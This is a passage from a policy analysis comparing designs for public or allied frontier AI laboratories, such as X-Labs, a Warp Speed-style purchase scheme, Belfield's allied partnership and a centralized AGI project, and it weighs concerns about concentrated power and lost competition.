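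Apertus shows that public institutions can train large language models. It is weak evidence of whether they could keep up with companies, because the Swiss team was not trying to, and because a $15 million run needs none of the long leases or enormous staff that a frontier developer has. The team also published the weights, so it did not have to guard them. A government that wanted its model for national security could not publish the weights and would have to protect them.

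### Designs for a public or joint laboratory

Proposals for a larger public role range from a modest testing laboratory to a government takeover of the most advanced AI development.

| Design | Who employs the researchers | Who holds the model | What it needs in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory for the Commerce Department | A university, company or nonprofit under contract | Companies, except for small models the laboratory trains | Existing rules for contractor-run centers |
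| X-Labs | Independent research organizations | The organization, unless its agreement gives the government a copy | Other transactions, which the funding agency can already use |
| Partnership like Operation Warp Speed | Companies | Companies, unless the government buys a copy | Other transactions and a very large appropriation |
| Allied public-private partnership | Mostly partner companies | The partnership, under American control | Agreements with allies, and authority for long contracts |
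| Central government project | The government or its contractors | The government | New money and probably new laws, or a broad use of emergency powers |

#### A laboratory for the Commerce Department

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a federally funded research and development center for AI. This legal category covers the contractor-run national laboratories, though such a center need not have a government site. The federation's main argument is about staff. It reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times as much. A contractor could pay more than the government does, and could offer the freedom to publish, which many companies don't.

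The new laboratory would mostly test models that others have trained, study how they work and help write technical standards. It might train small models for experiments. The federation suggests starting with dozens of people and a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Its example for the full version is the Software Engineering Institute, a defense research center at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

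This is a sensible plan for a testing laboratory, and it needs no new exemptions. Commerce would have to show that no existing organization can do the job, and then choose a contractor. But recent centers of this kind took about 18 months to set up, and by then the models the laboratory was meant to test might be several versions old.

#### X-Labs

Caleb Watney, who helps run IFP, proposed X-Labs in rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, and they are already under way. He wanted the government to fund at least 20 independent research organizations, at $10 million to $50 million a year each, instead of paying for one project at a time. He considers the national laboratories too bureaucratic, with antiquated hiring and purchasing systems. Nonprofit AI laboratories, "like early OpenAI or DeepMind," could apply.

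In May 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted the idea and announced $1.5 billion for it over ten years. It is paying through other transactions, and has since added AI for physical systems as a topic. The Federation of American Scientists supports the program. The official notice, which the procurement site Govly reproduces, offers up to $50 million a year for a first phase of 24 to 36 months, after which NSF will decide whether to continue. Watney had proposed seven years. The shorter term weakens his plan because experienced people are less likely to leave a secure job for an organization that may lose its funding in two years.

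Fifty million dollars would rent about 2,300 chips for a year. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, used about that many for several months to train Evo 2, a DNA model that Watney cites as the kind of work X-Labs should make possible. That budget is a good amount for scientific AI but far too little for a frontier model. The whole program averages $150 million a year, enough for three laboratories at the $50 million maximum.

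X-Labs have provoked the same complaint as Genesis. In June, NSF cut the budget of one unit in mathematics and physics by 30 percent and took $200 million from biology, according to *NSF cuts hundreds of science program budgets by up to 30%* (van Deelen, 2026). Unnamed sources suspect that the money is going to X-Labs, which had no funding in the 2026 budget. The timing fits, but the suspicion is unconfirmed.

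#### A partnership like Operation Warp Speed

The American government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to get COVID-19 vaccines quickly. The health and defense departments ran it together, and companies did nearly all of the development and manufacturing. The program backed six vaccines that used three technologies, since nobody knew which would work.

Operation Warp Speed's main tool was the advance purchase. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Pfizer paid for the research itself. Moderna, a smaller company, got nearly $1 billion for development and trials in addition to its advance purchase. The government paid some companies to manufacture doses before the trials had finished, knowing it might have to throw them away. Several of the agreements were other transactions,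 and Pfizer's went through Advanced Technology International, a consortium manager that handles a large amount of Pentagon money. Americans outside the trials began getting shots that December, seven months after the program launched.

The government could buy AI in the same way. It could promise $2 billion for a system that finds and repairs security flaws in power plant software, at a stated accuracy and price, and pay nothing if no company succeeds. Officials would not need to know how to train the model, and the companies could use their own staff and computers. As with Pfizer, the government would get the product and the company would keep the technology.

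A government promise to buy would work best for products that companies have little reason to make on their own. Frontier companies already have customers for general-purpose models, so a promise to buy one would mostly reward them for work they would do anyway. Vaccines also had a clear test, in trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. An AI company can train a model to do well on a known test without making it much better at the job, so the government would need expert evaluators and tests that the companies had not seen.

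#### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI companies build frontier models together. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work, other companies are subcontractors, and allied governments share the cost. Countries such as Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan would contribute their chip industries, and Britain and Canada would contribute their researchers.

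The partnership would start with a pilot in which the governments build one cluster, probably in the United States, and train one frontier model under strict security. Since the best existing chips would already have buyers, the governments would commit in advance to buy the next generation, as Warp Speed did with vaccines. If the pilot went well, they would scale up and eventually bring the remaining private projects into the partnership. Users in member countries would access the model over a network, or licensed organizations there could hold copies.

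Washington would probably make the final decisions, though allies and companies could object or leave. The F-35 program suggests that this would give them limited influence. Britain contributed about $2 billion to developing the aircraft, but in 2009 the Pentagon said it would not give any partner the software source code. Belfield himself mentions the program's notorious delays and cost overruns.

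He also compares the allied plan with purely private and purely national projects, ranking it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These are one researcher's judgments, and he notes that the field has no consensus. The low feasibility ranking looks right, since several parliaments would have to keep funding a project whose cost rises every year.

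#### A central government project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make such a program less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is wise.

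She describes a way to do it without buying the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept national defense contracts and can control the distribution of scarce materials. If the government took most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the act reaches that far without approval from Congress or the courts. Belfield thinks outright nationalization of the companies is very unlikely, because buying them at the market price would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would face fierce opposition in court and in Congress.

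Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to report to its leaders every quarter, whenever it increases the computing used for a model by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a dangerous ability on an agreed list. Staff and leaders could each stop the work in an emergency. A board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress would have to approve each new training run.

### Would one project have too much power?

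A single national project would put the most capable AI under one chain of command. A president could use it to spy on opponents or manipulate voters, and no rival laboratory would have a comparable system to detect the misuse. For this reason, Belfield ranks a national project below private companies on resistance to misuse.

Hastings-Woodhouse's board is meant to prevent that, but a president might be able to dismiss its members. Congress created the National Science Board in 1950 to oversee NSF, and in April 2026 the administration dismissed all of its members. A board that a president can dismiss at will would not stop that president from misusing AI. Congress could try to protect members from removal, but the courts might not uphold that protection.

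Supporters of a public project reply that a few companies already hold this power, and that nobody elected their executives. This is a serious point, especially if AI becomes much more capable. But companies compete with one another, and the government can investigate and regulate them. If the government ran the only frontier laboratory, it would have to police itself. Belfield's partnership is somewhat safer because misuse would be harder to hide from several allied governments, though those governments might know less than they think if the United States controlled the weights.

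### Would it end useful competition?

Companies learn from rivals' successes and lose customers when they make a bad model, but a single project that chose the wrong method might not find out for years. Warp Speed is good evidence for backing several teams. Only three of its six vaccines had American authorization by the spring of 2021, and if the government had funded only one of the others, Americans would have waited much longer for a vaccine.

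Belfield replies that competition also pushes companies to release models before testing them properly. A project with a secure lead could take its time. That is plausible, but it would also need a lead over other countries, and governments in a race have cut corners too. A public project could also set up rival teams inside one organization, as DARPA does, but the teams would have to share the chips.

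The Commerce laboratory, X-Labs and a Warp Speed partnership mostly avoid this problem because they leave the companies in business. For the same reason, they give the government much less control over what the companies build.

### Does the nuclear comparison fit?

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear history, most often from the Manhattan Project, where the comparison is weakest. The project had one customer and a clear endpoint, a working bomb, whereas frontier AI has a huge civilian market and each model is out of date within months. In 1942 the government also had no atomic bomb industry to displace. Highly enriched uranium is rare and very hard to produce, while a thief can copy a model's weights onto a few disks without removing the original.

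Belfield replies that the comparison works for chips, even if it fails for software. He notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the main items on the international list of controlled nuclear goods, while only one to three companies handle many of the steps in making advanced AI chips. Governments could therefore monitor large clusters more easily than they monitor nuclear equipment. His case is good as long as training still needs enormous clusters.

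Belfield also discusses civilian megaprojects as comparisons, including CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international fusion reactor in France. He admits that rivals can share these projects because they involve few secrets. They are also slow. In 2024 ITER postponed its full operation by four years, to 2039, according to AIP.

The Manhattan Project is a better guide to how a government might organize the work. As in frontier AI, most of the money went to infrastructure. The plants that made uranium and plutonium took more than four-fifths of it, while the laboratory at Los Alamos took about 4 percent. The project also relied on contractors. The University of California employed the scientists at Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. DuPont could accept so little because the government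 was not taking over its main business. An AI company would be giving up its most valuable product, so it would surely ask for a larger fee.
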